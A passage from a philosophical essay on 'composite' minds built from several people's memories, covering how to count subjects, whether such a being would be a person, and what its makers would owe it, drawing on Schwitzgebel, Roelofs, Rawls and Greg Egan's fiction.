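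Luke Roelofs defends combination in *Combining Minds* (2019), arguing that the same experience can belong both to a part and to the whole that contains it, just as a wall can belong both to a room and to a house. On this account, the whole is conscious because its parts are conscious and their experiences connect in the right way. James's twelve men lack those connections because they are merely standing in a row. In Coleman's case, Ann simply doesn't experience blue, which is different from experiencing its absence, so her experience of red could stay as it is within a larger experience that also includes blue.

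This seems a good answer to the charge of contradiction, though it doesn't show that any particular merger would succeed. Surprisingly, it also implies that if Ann's and Ben's subjects survive as parts, the merger adds a subject without removing any. Roelofs goes much further and accepts a radical form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present in the basic constituents of the world. Schwitzgebel and Nelson report that Roelofs thinks every collection of concrete things is a conscious subject of some kind. On that view, Ann and Ben already made up a subject before the operation. The operation would make that subject intelligent, but Roelofs doesn't think this would happen at an exact moment.

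### Neither one nor two

Roelofs imagines joining two brains one nerve connection at a time until they form a single unified subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that there are only four ways to describe this: the number of subjects stays the same throughout, there were never any subjects, the number changes abruptly at one connection, or it changes gradually. Hardly anyone can accept the first two, apart from radical panpsychists and people who deny that there are conscious subjects. An abrupt change is hard to believe because one connection makes almost no difference to how the brains work. That leaves a gradual change, with a stretch in the middle where there is no definite whole number of subjects.

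They illustrate that stretch with two alien brains that slowly fuse. At first, each alien has a million experiences of its own and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor, so they are plainly two subjects. At the end, they share a million experiences, except that one sees a green dot at the left edge of its vision and the other sees a red dot at the right. That is more like one subject who is very slightly disunified. Halfway through, many experiences are shared and many aren't. A half-finished merger of Ann and Ben might experience the deathbed together with a tune, and the tune together with the barn, but never the deathbed together with the barn.

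Many people find it inconceivable that a mind could contain anything but a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine such a mind contradicts itself, because it asks someone to unite in one act of imagination experiences that aren't unified. This answers the objection but doesn't prove that such minds are possible. The argument that they are possible assumes that consciousness depends on complex physical processes that come in degrees. People who believe in indivisible souls will reject that assumption, and Tononi's theory, in its later versions, always gives a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think the theory does so only by drawing implausibly sharp lines.

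The number of subjects matters in practice because it affects how many persons there are. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, imagine a computer in orbit that is closely linked to 200 robots on the planet below. With weak links there are 201 persons. With strong enough links there is one, spread over 201 places. In between, there is at least one person but no definite number. If a robot makes a promise in this middle case, it is unclear whether the robot or the whole system has made it. If a robot jumps into a volcano on the computer's orders, it might be committing suicide, or the system might be giving up something like a limb.

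### Echo and Alpha

In the television series *Dollhouse* (2009–2010), a company removes people's personalities and rents out their bodies, imprinting a new personality for each job. Its heroine, Echo, is closer to a composite than Rachael or K. In the first episode she is a hostage negotiator whose personality comes from several real people. One of them was abducted as a child, and Echo recognises the abductor.

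At the end of the first season, Alpha, an escaped subject of the company's work, loads all of Echo's earlier imprints into her at once, thirty-eight by her count. The same thing had happened to him by accident, in what the series calls a "composite event". He became violent, and his personalities interrupt and argue with one another, so he seems like several people. He expects Echo to join him, but she turns against him. In the second season she learns to call on the imprints' skills when she needs them, and she regards herself as someone other than Caroline, the woman who first had her body, so she seems like one person with an unusual past.

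People with dissociative identity disorder are poor real-life examples of Alpha. Clinicians diagnose the disorder when someone has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory that ordinary forgetting doesn't explain. Many link it to severe abuse in childhood, though some researchers think suggestion also plays a part. The barriers between the states may be less complete than they seem to the patient. In 2012 Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally tested whether eleven patients recognised details from their own lives that they said they couldn't remember in their current state, and found signs that they did. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable* (2024) includes the disorder, with a "maybe", among cases where there may be no definite number of subjects. The disorder also differs from a composite because its personality states all developed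 in one person's life, whereas a composite is made from several people's memories.

### How to tell

Echo and Alpha have much the same contents, so the difference between them must be in how each uses those contents. An engineer could therefore look at how a merger of Ann, Ben and Cleo uses its contents.

The engineer could ask the composite which kitchen was warmer, the one with the yellow oilcloth or the one with the stone floor. A single subject with access to all the memories can recall both kitchens and compare them. If there are two subjects, one has to tell the other about its kitchen, much as Joe's left hand had to direct his guesses. A quick answer doesn't prove that there is only one subject, because two might have become good at exchanging cues. But the engineer, unlike a neurologist, can find every channel through which a cue might pass, block it, and ask again.

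She could also watch what the merger does when its donors' concerns compete. Suppose Ann's nephew asks for help on the afternoon Ben's brother wants to meet. One subject would normally settle on a plan for the whole afternoon, even a poor one, while several might start carrying out different plans with the same body. Such conflict is weaker evidence of several subjects than it seems, because some split-brain patients have an "alien hand" that reaches for one piece of clothing while the patient is choosing another. According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, these patients regard this as an annoying movement of their own limb and don't report another personality taking over.

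How a composite resolves a conflict may help show whether it is one subject or several. If Cleo's habits incline it to spend the evening alone at the piano and Ben's incline it to go out and find company, a single person would hesitate, decide and perhaps regret the decision, while two would bargain, with one getting tonight and the other tomorrow, and might bluff or keep secrets. If Ben could plan something and hide the plan from Ann while she was awake and looking for it, that would be strong evidence that Ann and Ben were still separate subjects.

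Passing this test doesn't rule out smaller subjects inside a larger one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that a mind made of other minds might feel their disagreement as its own ambivalence. But if a merger could compare the kitchens and keep to one plan, hesitation alone would give its friends no reason to treat it as three people. A merger made only by connecting the donors' outputs, like the two small networks placed side by side, would probably fail the test. A merger might also pass on some days and fail on others, in which case there may be no correct number of subjects.

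### A thousand voters by Tuesday

Counting minds becomes much harder if a mind can divide and merge at will. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) describes a "fission-fusion monster" with a mind much like a human's. On Monday it is one individual. On Tuesday it divides into a thousand copies that do different tasks. On Wednesday they recombine into one individual that remembers what all of them did. On Thursday it divides again, and this time 200 of the copies leave permanently to live their own lives.

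If every copy gets a vote, the monster can divide just before an election. In a town with 900 other voters, its thousand copies would have a majority. It could collect a thousand government cheques in the same way, or take up most of the places at the local college. But if the copies have to share one vote and one cheque, the 200 who want to live independently will be poor and have almost no political influence. They could escape this only by merging back, which for each of them might be like dying. A rule might give a share only to copies that had lived apart for some minimum time, but the monster could get around it by dividing earlier.

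Overlapping subjects also raise a problem about welfare, because they might share a single pain. Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo ask whether we should then count the pain itself or the subjects who feel it. Suppose two friends share the sensations of one hand, and somebody hits it with a hammer. Both are in agony, but if painkillers are scarce and we count the pain only once, two strangers in moderate pain would take priority over them. This favours counting subjects. But on Lewis's account of persons, all the donors survive in a merger and share its later life. Counting subjects would then make a toothache in a merger of a hundred donors a hundred times as bad as anyone else's, which is absurd.

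Roelofs and Sebo prefer to count experiences, but they add that much of a pain's badness comes from its effect on the rest of someone's mind, such as fear, frustrated plans and bad memories. Suppose a hammer blow is ten units bad for an ordinary person, so that hitting two separate people is twenty units bad. If the linked friends share only one unit of raw sensation, and each has nine units of distress of their own, the total is 1 + 9 + 9 = 19, nearly the same as for two people. If they share 9.8 units and each has only 0.2 of their own, the total is 9.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 10.2, nearly the same as for one. This method doesn't require anyone to decide first how many subjects there are. But it depends on the badness of pain being spread through the mind in this way, and Roelofs and Sebo accept that discoveries about the brain could count against that. They also leave open a case in which doctors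 temporarily fuse two patients so that both go through a painful procedure as a single stream of experience. It isn't clear whether this halves the suffering or just makes the same suffering belong to both patients.

A composite that stays as it was made is much easier to deal with than the monster. If it now has one point of view, having had three donors doesn't entitle it to three votes. Even if a badly joined composite were somewhere between one subject and three, a town clerk could assign it a fixed number of votes, because it couldn't become a thousand voters the night before an election.

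## Would a composite be a person, and in what sense a new one?

A town clerk who gives the composite a vote has decided that it is a person. If she also calls it a new person, she could mean one of three things. She could mean that a person now exists where there was only equipment before, or that the composite is a separate individual from Ann, Ben and Cleo, whose memories it has. She could also mean that its character is unlike any of theirs, as a man may come home from the army a new person.

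Each of these can be true when the other two are false, as some cases involving only Ann show.

| Case | Is it a person? | Is it distinct from Ann? | Is its character unlike hers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann next Tuesday | Yes | No | No |
| Ann after a stroke that changes her temperament | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ann with very severe dementia, on strict theories of personhood | No | No | Yes |
| A perfect copy of Ann, made while she is alive | Yes | Yes | No |
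| The same copy, stored and never switched on | No | Yes | No |
| Ann's dog | No | Yes | Yes |

Most of the confusion is about the copy that is awake. There are now two women, so one of them is new, but a stranger who got to know the copy would learn nothing about her character that he couldn't have learned from Ann. That changes once the two have lived apart for a while.

If the donors contribute equally, the composite is almost certainly distinct from all of them, because it can't be two people at once and there is no reason to identify it with one donor rather than another. On Lewis's view, though, a merger is all of its donors, so it is not a new person, however odd its character.

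Whether the character is new depends on how the engineer made the composite. A patchwork gets its temperament from whatever mind the engineer starts with, and if that mind is modelled on Ann's, the result may just be Ann's character with some strange memories. A merger is more likely to have a new character. Ben has avoided talking to his brother about the barn for thirty years, and Cleo works every morning on whatever she finds hardest. A mind with Ben's shame and Cleo's habits might write to the brother within a week, which Ben would never do and Cleo has no reason to do.

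It is harder to say whether the composite is a person at all.

### Wanting to want something else

Locke defines a person as a thinker aware of itself over time, and a composite could meet that definition fairly easily. At noon, for example, it can wonder why it was so frightened at breakfast. It also mistakenly believes that it is the boy who lit the fire, but the definition doesn't require it to be right about everything. Only Locke's theory of identity causes a problem, because it would make the composite both the boy and the nurse.

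Harry Frankfurt set a stricter standard for personhood in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to quit instead. The other doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt called the second man a wanton and denied that he was a person, because a person cares about what moves him to act.

A composite should have plenty of desires to take sides between. If it has both Cleo's wish to be alone at the piano and Ben's wish for company, and it cares which wish decides how it spends its evenings, it passes the test. But that concern must also have a source. Suppose Ann has always disliked her own impatience. If the engineer transfers the dislike without the impatience, the composite wants to restrain a fault it doesn't have. If he also transfers Ben's bad temper, Ann's dislike may become directed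 at that, and it is fair to ask whether the composite is controlling itself or whether part of Ann is controlling part of Ben.

Frankfurt didn't think the source of a desire mattered, and he later wrote that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for what he did because of it. Alfred Mele disagrees. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he imagines a dean who has brainwashers secretly give an easy-going philosopher the values of a hard-working colleague. The next morning she wants to work all day and is glad that she does, but Mele denies that she is running her own life. He seems right about her, but much of what is wrong in her case is that the brainwashers destroyed the values she already had. The composite had no earlier values to destroy, and it got its first values from other people, as everyone does.

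### Dennett's list and Rawls's two powers

Daniel Dennett set out six conditions for being a person in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976). A person is rational, has beliefs and desires, is treated in a certain way by others, can treat them the same way in return, uses language, and is conscious of itself in a way other animals are not.

A composite that remembers being twelve in two places at once can still be rational, though rationality might seem the hardest condition on this list for it to meet. Most people believe some things that can't all be true, and their rationality depends on how they respond when they notice. A composite that notices the conflict and starts asking questions about its childhood is responding rationally.

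The condition about treatment is more awkward, because it depends partly on other people. If the engineer only ran tests on the composite and never talked to it, the composite would seem to fail for reasons that had nothing to do with it. It would be better to require that treating it as a person would make sense, whether or not anyone does. Dennett thought of a person as an ideal that human beings only approach. He thought any cutoff for being close enough would be arbitrary, and he didn't offer his list as a pass-or-fail test.

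Consciousness is the condition for personhood that an engineer would find hardest to check. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that it may not be necessary. They use a test from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that every person has two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, and the other is the ability to have a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what is worth pursuing in life. In their view, an artificial system could have both without feeling anything, and would then be a person in the political sense. They don't think any present AI system qualifies, and they expect one would only if its makers deliberately designed it to.

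A composite would have more to start from, because it would have its sources' memories. Ben's shame at letting his brother take the blame shows that he has a sense of justice. Ann and Cleo both have ideas about what makes a life good, Ann's centred on her family and Cleo's on music. To have a conception of the good, the composite would have to be able to form one, live by it and revise it, rather than merely swing between Ann's and Cleo's. Anyone who thinks that a person must also be able to feel will not find a sense of justice and a conception of the good sufficient, but even they can accept that these two powers are a large part of what distinguishes a person from a mouse.

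### A past that never happened

Schechtman's account is the hardest for a composite to satisfy. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she argues that someone becomes a person by understanding their life as a continuing story. Most of the story stays in the background, where it shapes what the person expects and plans. But they must be able to explain parts of it when it makes sense to ask, such as why they are afraid of matches. The story must also fit the basic facts.

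A man who believes he is Napoleon may have a rich and orderly story, but it fails because it contradicts the facts. Schechtman doesn't disqualify people for ordinary mistakes, such as putting a holiday in the wrong year. She cares about the facts because persons live with other persons. They make agreements, accept blame and recognise one another, and they can't do much of this with someone who expects them to treat him as Napoleon.

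On its first morning, the composite is wrong about nearly everything it thinks happened to it. If it phones Ben's brother and talks about "our" father, the brother will be confused.

If this means that it isn't a person, Rachael wasn't one either until Deckard told her about the niece, and Tyrell could stop someone from being a person by lying to her convincingly. That is hard to accept. Schechtman could reply that being a person in her sense comes in degrees. Rachael also differs from the man who thinks he is Napoleon. She had good reasons for her story, including a photograph, and gave it up when she learned the truth, while he keeps his whatever anyone shows him. It seems fairer to require that a person's story be open to correction than that it already be true.

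The engineer could give the composite the facts it needs to correct its story. After a long conversation, the composite might say that it began on Tuesday, that an engineer made it from records of three people, that it avoids matches because Ben burned down a barn, and that it can play because Cleo practised. This account would be true and would explain the composite's habits.

For a composite with clashing memories, the true story is also more coherent than what it believed before, because no one lives through two twelfth years. This isn't so if the engineer has smoothed the memories over, for instance by inventing a house move between Ann's kitchen and Ben's. That composite already has a coherent story, and learning the truth would disrupt it. An engineer who wants to spare the composite confusion may therefore make learning the truth much worse.

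If Evans is right, a composite's memories will still feel like its own after it learns that they came from other people. But people can recognize that a feeling is false even when it persists. An amputee may go on feeling a missing foot for years and still know not to stand on it.

The corrected story is very short. After its first week, the composite has seven days of its own and many inherited memories. But it also has a future, and any plans it makes are part of its story.

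### Must it live for a while first?

Some philosophers think even having thoughts requires a past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical double of him. The double moves into his house and appears to write philosophy, and his friends can't tell the difference. Davidson denied that it meant anything by its words or had any thoughts, because it had never learned any words through contact with the things they stand for.

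Many people find Davidson's conclusion hard to believe. Even if he was right, his argument wouldn't apply to the composite or to a copy, because their contents did not arise by chance. The composite's use of the word "barn", for example, goes back through the engineer's records to Ben, who learned it among real barns.

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), about digital creatures whose owners have to bring them up much like children, raises a different doubt. Ana, a former zookeeper who raises one, thinks twenty years' worth of common sense takes twenty years to acquire, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". The Strange Horizons reviewer who quotes her isn't convinced. The creatures say "tringle" for "triangle", as a toddler might, and he sees no reason why a digital mind couldn't check a built-in dictionary.

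Suppose Ana is right that there are no short cuts. Copying isn't a short cut in her sense, because Ann, Ben and Cleo did spend the years, and the engineer has only duplicated the result. The composite can know how to calm a frightened patient without having worked on a ward. But nobody has spent any time being this particular mixture. Ann goes quiet when she is angry and Ben throws things, so the composite doesn't yet know what it does when it is angry.

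Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that the two moral powers belong to someone over time, and that Rawls speaks of their exercise "over a complete life". They say that a system that ran for only a few minutes might have feelings, but that it is much less clear that it could be a person. This is a reason to doubt that a composite built for one afternoon's experiment would be a person. A composite that will go on existing could still meet the requirement when it is new.

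A well-made composite would pass Locke's and Frankfurt's tests from its first day, and would probably come close enough to Dennett's ideal. It would pass Schechtman's test more fully as it learned where it came from and did things of its own. A human baby, by contrast, has a true history from the start but cannot yet pass any of these tests.

### Two genomes and a lot of teachers

The best argument that a composite could be a new person compares it to a child. A child gets her genes from her parents, learns to talk from her family and to read from a teacher, and picks up jokes, prejudices and habits from people she will later forget. Almost everything in her came from somebody else, yet we still regard her as a new person, not as her mother or a combination of her parents. It isn't obvious why a composite made from other people's memories should be different.

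A parent has 23 pairs of chromosomes and passes on one from each pair. If we ignore the swapping of pieces within pairs, that gives 2²³ possible sets, or about 8.4 million. A couple can therefore produce 2²³ × 2²³ = 2⁴⁶ combinations, or about 70 trillion. If a composite has 100 units and the engineer can take each from any of three donors, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible composites, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, whereas a copy of Ann can be made in only one way.

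A composite chosen at random would therefore almost certainly be a combination that had never existed before. But people might not notice the difference, because changing a single unit is enough to make a combination new. Identical twins start with practically the same genome and are still two people, so a new combination isn't what makes a child a distinct person. A copy of Ann is rather like a twin who first appears at forty with all her sister's memories.

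The comparison with a child breaks down because parents don't pass on their memories. Genes affect a child's temperament and what she finds easy, but they don't give her a memory of her mother's wedding. She has to learn about it from her mother, and she doesn't then think that she was the bride. A composite receives the memories themselves, and each seems to it to be a memory of the composite's own past.

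A child also exists while other people are forming her. Her mother can teach her a religion, but the girl already has likes, fears and a stubborn streak, and at fifteen she can refuse to go to church. The engineer finished giving the composite its beliefs before there was anyone to object. It can later review them and reject some, but it will have to judge them by other beliefs the engineer gave it.

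Neither difference makes the composite one of its donors, just as a child is not one of her parents. But both make its character less new than a child's, at least at first, because it starts with so many details from particular people's lives. After thirty years, most of its vivid memories might be of its own life, and it would resemble somebody who had an unusual upbringing. The comparison with a child is weakest on whether the composite is a person at all. People usually count a baby as a person, or treat her as one, because she is human or because of what she will become, and neither reason clearly applies to a machine.

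### "Make it whole"

Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010) is a warning about building people from parts. Nasim, a computer scientist at a virtual reality company in Tehran, wants more lifelike "proxies", or computer-controlled characters. She starts from a public map of the human brain that combines scans of thousands of dead organ donors. She calls the result a "digital mosaic of corpse brains", in a line quoted by Strange Horizons, and expects most people to find it about as promising as a car engine based on twitching frog legs.

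Nasim makes several kinds of proxy. One has the motor skills of the captain of Iran's football team but not his personality. Another, Fariba, combines recordings of several women doing simple tasks such as thinking of a word or matching a picture. Nasim wonders whether Fariba might be conscious for a few seconds at a time, but this composite has no conception of herself, forgets everything, and fails every test in this section.

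The third kind is more ambitious. Martin, a journalist, has cancer and a young son, Javeed. In *Russell Letson reviews Greg Egan*, Letson (2010) explains that Martin wants to leave something of himself that the boy can turn to for guidance. To make Virtual Martin, Nasim scans him while showing him pictures and prompting his memories, then adjusts the general model, an average of thousands of strangers, until it responds as he does. The novel calls this side-loading.

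Logos con carne's *Egan*, a blog post about the novel, describes how Martin tests the proxy. He enters the virtual world disguised as his son and misbehaves on purpose. The proxy reacts far too harshly, and Martin is appalled. After Martin's death, Nasim decides that copying a complete person would be a noble aim, but that forcing an "abridged, mutilated person" through the first available opening is not. The book ends with the line "If you want to make it human, make it whole."

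Logos con carne takes this to mean that the engineer has to recreate the entire brain, since every part of it matters. Nigel Seel, who reviewed the novel for ScienceFiction.com, called the line "both too restrictive and too woolly". It is too restrictive because people can lose large parts of their memory, and sometimes of their brains, and remain persons, and too woolly because it doesn't say what has to be whole.

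It could mean that the mind must have everything a mind needs, such as memory, judgement and self-control, or that it must contain all of one particular person. Virtual Martin falls short in both ways, so we can't learn from his failure which one matters. A merger of Ann, Ben and Cleo might have everything a mind needs. And a father whose judgement had been replaced by a wiser friend's might have passed Martin's test, though Martin might not have wanted that father as a replacement.

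Nasim's earlier work in the novel supports this reading. Before she moved to Tehran, she combined thousands of scans of zebra finches into a model that produced songs of its own. Nobody objected that the model wasn't a particular finch, and its song system was complete enough to work even though it came from many birds.

*Zendegi* gives a good reason to fear unfinished minds, and composites made in a hurry would often be unfinished. But it gives much less reason to think that having several donors makes a mind less than a person.

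Egan's later story "Bit Players" (2014) makes the opposite possibility easier to imagine. AustLit's catalogue entry, *Bit Players*, describes a woman who wakes with no memory of her past in a world where gravity pulls sideways, and who begins to question the official explanation. Egan's page of story extracts, *Miscellaneous Fiction*, includes the moment when the woman, Sagreda, learns that she is in a game. She and the others are part of the scenery, and the company will delete them if they let a paying customer see that they know it.

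In *Why is Everything Tilted?* (2014), a MetaFilter discussion of Egan's story, one reader asks why the characters see through the game so quickly. He refers to the "contributors" from whom the company made them and guesses that the characters were "slapped together from cryonics patients", since people who pay to have their brains frozen would be quick to suspect that they had woken up in a simulation. Another reader takes the story, in which cardboard characters turn out to be able to think, as a reply to Adam Roberts, a novelist and literature professor who had criticised Egan for caring more about concepts than characters.

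Sagreda doubts what she is told, works out what sort of thing she is, and has to decide what to do about it. If a real being did that, it would be hard to deny that it was a person merely because its maker had used several people's brains. Egan can stipulate that she thinks, but an engineer couldn't. Although Sagreda's life story is short, she has a clear advantage over both Rachael and the composite because she has no false childhood to unlearn.

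This suggests that an engineer who wanted to make a new person, and didn't need any of the donors to live on, might do better to leave out their episodic memories. He could include Ann's way with frightened people, Ben's skill with wood and Cleo's ear for music without their memories of the deathbed, the barn and the lessons.

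## What would be owed to a composite, and does its borrowed past wrong it?

An engineer can spare a composite a false childhood by leaving out the donors' memories. Including them may wrong the composite, but only if a composite can be wronged at all. Some people will doubt that it can, because it was made in a laboratory and its memories came from Ann, Ben and Cleo.

### Does it matter where a mind came from?

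Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that a being's origin doesn't in itself affect how much moral consideration it deserves. If one being deserves more consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must justify it. Some possible artificial beings don't differ from humans in any relevant way, so they deserve about as much consideration as humans do.

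On one view, only psychological and social differences could affect a being's moral status, such as how it reasons and feels, or whether it is someone's child or fellow citizen. What it is made of matters only if that affects its psychology or its relationships. The origin of the replicants in *Blade Runner* would therefore not affect their status once we know how they think, feel and live with others.

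The argument easily covers a full copy of Ann, provided the copy is conscious, because it has Ann's psychology. A composite is a slightly harder case, because no human being remembers being twelve in two places. But anyone who would deny it rights for that reason has to explain why having such unusual memories matters, since people with amnesia or delusions about their past keep their rights.

Another of Schwitzgebel and Garza's arguments works better for copies than for composites. If surgeons replace a small part of Ann's brain with an artificial part that does exactly the same job, she keeps her rights. They could repeat this until she was wholly artificial, and she would still have her rights. The argument requires each new part to leave her psychology as it was, so it can't lead from Ann to a mind that also remembers Ben's barn. One could loosen it to let foreign memories be added one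 at a time, since gaining a single one doesn't take away anyone's rights either. Small changes can add up to a large one, as they do in Parfit's series of operations that ends with Greta Garbo. But if the mind reasons and feels as well after each change as before it, it's hard to see what it could have lost that matters to its rights.

On its first day, the composite's only relationship is with the engineer who made it. Schwitzgebel and Garza think a maker owes more to such a being than to a human stranger, because he is responsible for its existence and much of its character. They compare him to a parent, an employer and a god. The parent comparison doesn't quite fit, because the composite may have mature judgement as soon as it wakes. The god comparison may be the closest, since the engineer chose what the composite would fear and whom it would miss.

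### Feeling pain and making claims

Many philosophers think that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, gives a being moral status. On this view, a composite's moral status doesn't depend on whose memories it has, or on whether it has any. Even Fariba, the forgetful composite in *Zendegi*, would have moral status if she could suffer during her few seconds of consciousness.

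Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this view misses what matters most about persons. They remark that nobody seriously doubts that pigs are sentient, yet this has done little to improve how pigs are treated. They rely instead on Rawls's two moral powers, which they don't think require feeling. Rawls called a being with those powers a "self-authenticating source of valid claims", meaning that it can make demands on others in its own name.

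Suppose the engineer wants to delete the composite painlessly in its sleep. Someone who cares only about good and bad experiences can object that the composite will miss some pleasant years, but might withdraw the objection if a happier mind replaced it. If the composite is a person in Rawls's sense, its refusal counts against the deletion even if its replacement would be happier.

The two views agree about a composite that has feelings, a sense of justice and plans of its own. They disagree about composites that lack some of these. An average of many brains might feel pain but have no idea what it wanted from life. A merger on hardware that can't support feeling might have Ben's conscience and Cleo's ambitions but feel nothing. Schwitzgebel points out that we have never had to choose between such criteria, because human beings surpass other animals on all of them.

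Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe four ways to respond to the prospect of persons that can't feel. We could add sentience to Rawls's requirements, abandon his conception of the person, give artificial persons the same rights and duties as humans, or accept them as persons but work out afresh what we and they owe each other. They tentatively prefer the last, because artificial persons might differ greatly from us in what keeps them in existence and why they cooperate. They are thinking mainly of agents built on language models, but a copy of Ann would want much the same things as Ann, and a well-made merger would have recognisably human wants too. The case for simply giving copies and mergers the same rights as humans is therefore stronger than it is for those agents.

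Being easy to duplicate might still make some difference. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that if one being splits into five and one of the five dies ten minutes later, this is less of a tragedy than the death of a being who was the only one of its kind. A copy of Ann is like one of the five when it wakes, while a composite may be the only one of its kind, unless the engineer has kept a backup. Kent asks whether running the same conscious life a hundred times on a computer is a hundred times as valuable as running it once. His runs are sealed off from the world and identical in every detail, but a copy of Ann who can talk to people will soon be living a life of her own, and then her death is as much of a loss as anyone's.

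### A fifteen per cent chance of being a person

The engineer may not know whether the composite feels anything. Schwitzgebel calls the resulting problem the Full Rights Dilemma. Denying the composite rights risks enslaving or killing a person, while granting them risks sacrificing human beings for a machine that feels nothing.

He imagines a system that we think has a 15% chance of being a person and that costs $10 a month to run. Deleting it to save the money would be like taking a one-in-six risk of someone's death to save the price of a streaming subscription. But if a fire threatened six such machines in one room and five people in another, treating the machines as full equals would require us to save them rather than the people.

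A compromise would be to give each machine 15% of a person's weight. The six machines would then count as 0.9 of a person, so we would save the humans. It would take 34 machines to outweigh five people, since 34 × 0.15 = 5.1. Schwitzgebel finds this unsatisfactory because nobody thinks the machines are really worth 15% of a person. If they are our equals, the compromise treats them as second-class, and if they are only appliances, it would let five people die to save 34 of them.

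Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that engineers avoid the problem by building only systems that are clearly persons or clearly not. Schwitzgebel admits that this could block valuable research for a long time and would take an unlikely degree of cooperation among companies and governments. The question may be pressing, since in *Humanlike*, a book under contract, he expects that within five to thirty years there will be systems that "might, but only might" deserve humanlike rights.

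Asking a composite whether it is conscious wouldn't help much. It would say yes because Ann, Ben and Cleo would all have said yes, and it could describe grief in detail because Ann felt it. The same is true of a copy of Ann, but if the copy behaves exactly as she does, the main remaining doubt is whether its hardware can support feeling. With a composite, we would also have to find out whether its parts had combined to form a person. Under Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy, composites would therefore have to wait longer than copies.

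The engineer might try to find out whether the composite is a person by running it in a simulated village that it takes for a real one. Schwitzgebel compares this kind of test to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set and his neighbours are actors. If the composite turns out to be a person, the engineer has already wronged it by deceiving and spying on it.

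### When to tell it the truth

A composite can be deceived from the moment it wakes, even if nobody has lied to it. If the engineer doesn't tell it where its memories came from, it will act on false beliefs. For example, it might turn down a job abroad to stay near a man it wrongly believes is its father.

A composite's pleasure in playing a nocturne is real whoever took the lessons. Kent mentions an argument that a simulated life would have no value if the person living it were deceived enough about their situation, and that goes too far. But the composite is entitled to know which of its plans depend on a mistake. A copy of Ann mainly needs to be told that she is a copy. The sister she remembers did die, and the nephew exists, though he may be the original Ann's nephew and not hers. A composite has to learn the source of each memory separately.

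The closest real evidence about when to tell a composite that its past is borrowed comes from people conceived with donated sperm or eggs. Many parents used to keep this secret, often on medical advice. Jadva, Freeman and colleagues (2009), in *The experiences of adolescents and adults conceived by sperm donation*, surveyed 165 members of an online registry that helps people find their donors and half-siblings. Those who had learned the truth later in life reported more negative feelings about it than those who had learned early. People with a mother and a father were more often angry at their mothers about the lies, and most commonly felt sympathy for their fathers.

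These volunteers had joined a registry to look for relatives, so they may have cared more than usual about their origins. Turner and Coyle (2000) had a similar problem in *What does it mean to be a donor offspring?*, because they found the 16 adults they questioned through support networks. Many of these adults described mistrust within their families and a sense of having lost part of who they were.

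*A longitudinal study of families formed through third-party assisted reproduction* (Golombok, Jones and colleagues, 2023) avoided much of this bias by following families from the child's infancy. When the children were 20, the study compared 65 families who had used egg donation, sperm donation or surrogacy with 52 who had conceived without help. The young adults in the two groups were equally well adjusted. Within the assisted group, those who had learned about their origins before age seven had less negative relationships with their mothers than those who learned later. But parents who tell a child early may also be more open about everything else, so the timing may not explain the whole difference.

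Together, the studies support telling people early and give little reason to think that an unusual origin is harmful in itself. Both conclusions are encouraging for a composite, but the comparison has limits. A woman who learns at thirty that she was donor-conceived still had the childhood she remembers, with the same father in it, while a composite learns that it never lived the childhood it remembers. Much of the woman's anger also comes from being lied to for thirty years by people she trusted, and a composite that has just been created has not had time to form that kind of trust.

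It is also unclear what "early" would mean for a mind that starts out as an adult. A four-year-old can hear about the donor before she has any settled view of where babies come from, so she never has to give one up. The composite wakes up already mistaken about its past, so the nearest thing to telling it early is telling it on the first day. But the engineer, unlike a parent, could include the truth among the things the composite knows when it wakes. It might then remember the barn and know at once, as Jane knows about Venice, that it wasn't the one who was there.

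### Memories that keep someone in line

Tyrell gave his replicants memories to control them, for the company's sake. If he had done it only to steady them, one could compare him to a doctor. Someone could also misuse a composite's memories to control it. A hospital that wants a nurse who never refuses a night shift might order a composite with Ann's memory of her promise to her sister, hoping it will feel the same sense of duty to its patients.

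All parents try to shape their children's characters, and some tell them made-up stories to teach them morals, so influence alone can't be what wrongs a composite. The wrong doesn't depend on secrecy either. In Blade Runner 2049, K knew that his memories were implants, and the company still relied on them to keep him stable. An engineer who tells the composite everything could still control it through the guilt in its borrowed memories, just as a man can know why he is afraid of his boss and stay afraid.

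Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) propose a stricter standard in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. If we make an artificial being that deserves as much consideration as a human, we should design it to respect itself and leave it free to explore values other than those we gave it. The hospital would fail to meet this standard if it had chosen the memory of the promise so that the nurse would feel unable to say no. It might meet the standard if the nurse could think the promise over, decide that it was Ann's, and ask for the night off. The standard allows designers to give a composite a strong sense of duty, just as parents may raise a child to be conscientious.

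This danger is greater for composites than for copies. A faithful copy of Ann has her whole character, including her stubbornness, and the hospital has to take all of it. When the hospital combines several donors, it can choose the most useful part of each.

### Inheriting the worst night of someone's life

Ben has had more than thirty years to get used to his memory of the fire. If the engineer copies the terror of that night without the years that followed, the composite will remember the fire as if it had just happened. The composite may also get Ann's deathbed and whatever was worst in Cleo's life. Such memories tend to be vivid, so an engineer who selects for vividness could give one mind the worst memories of three people.

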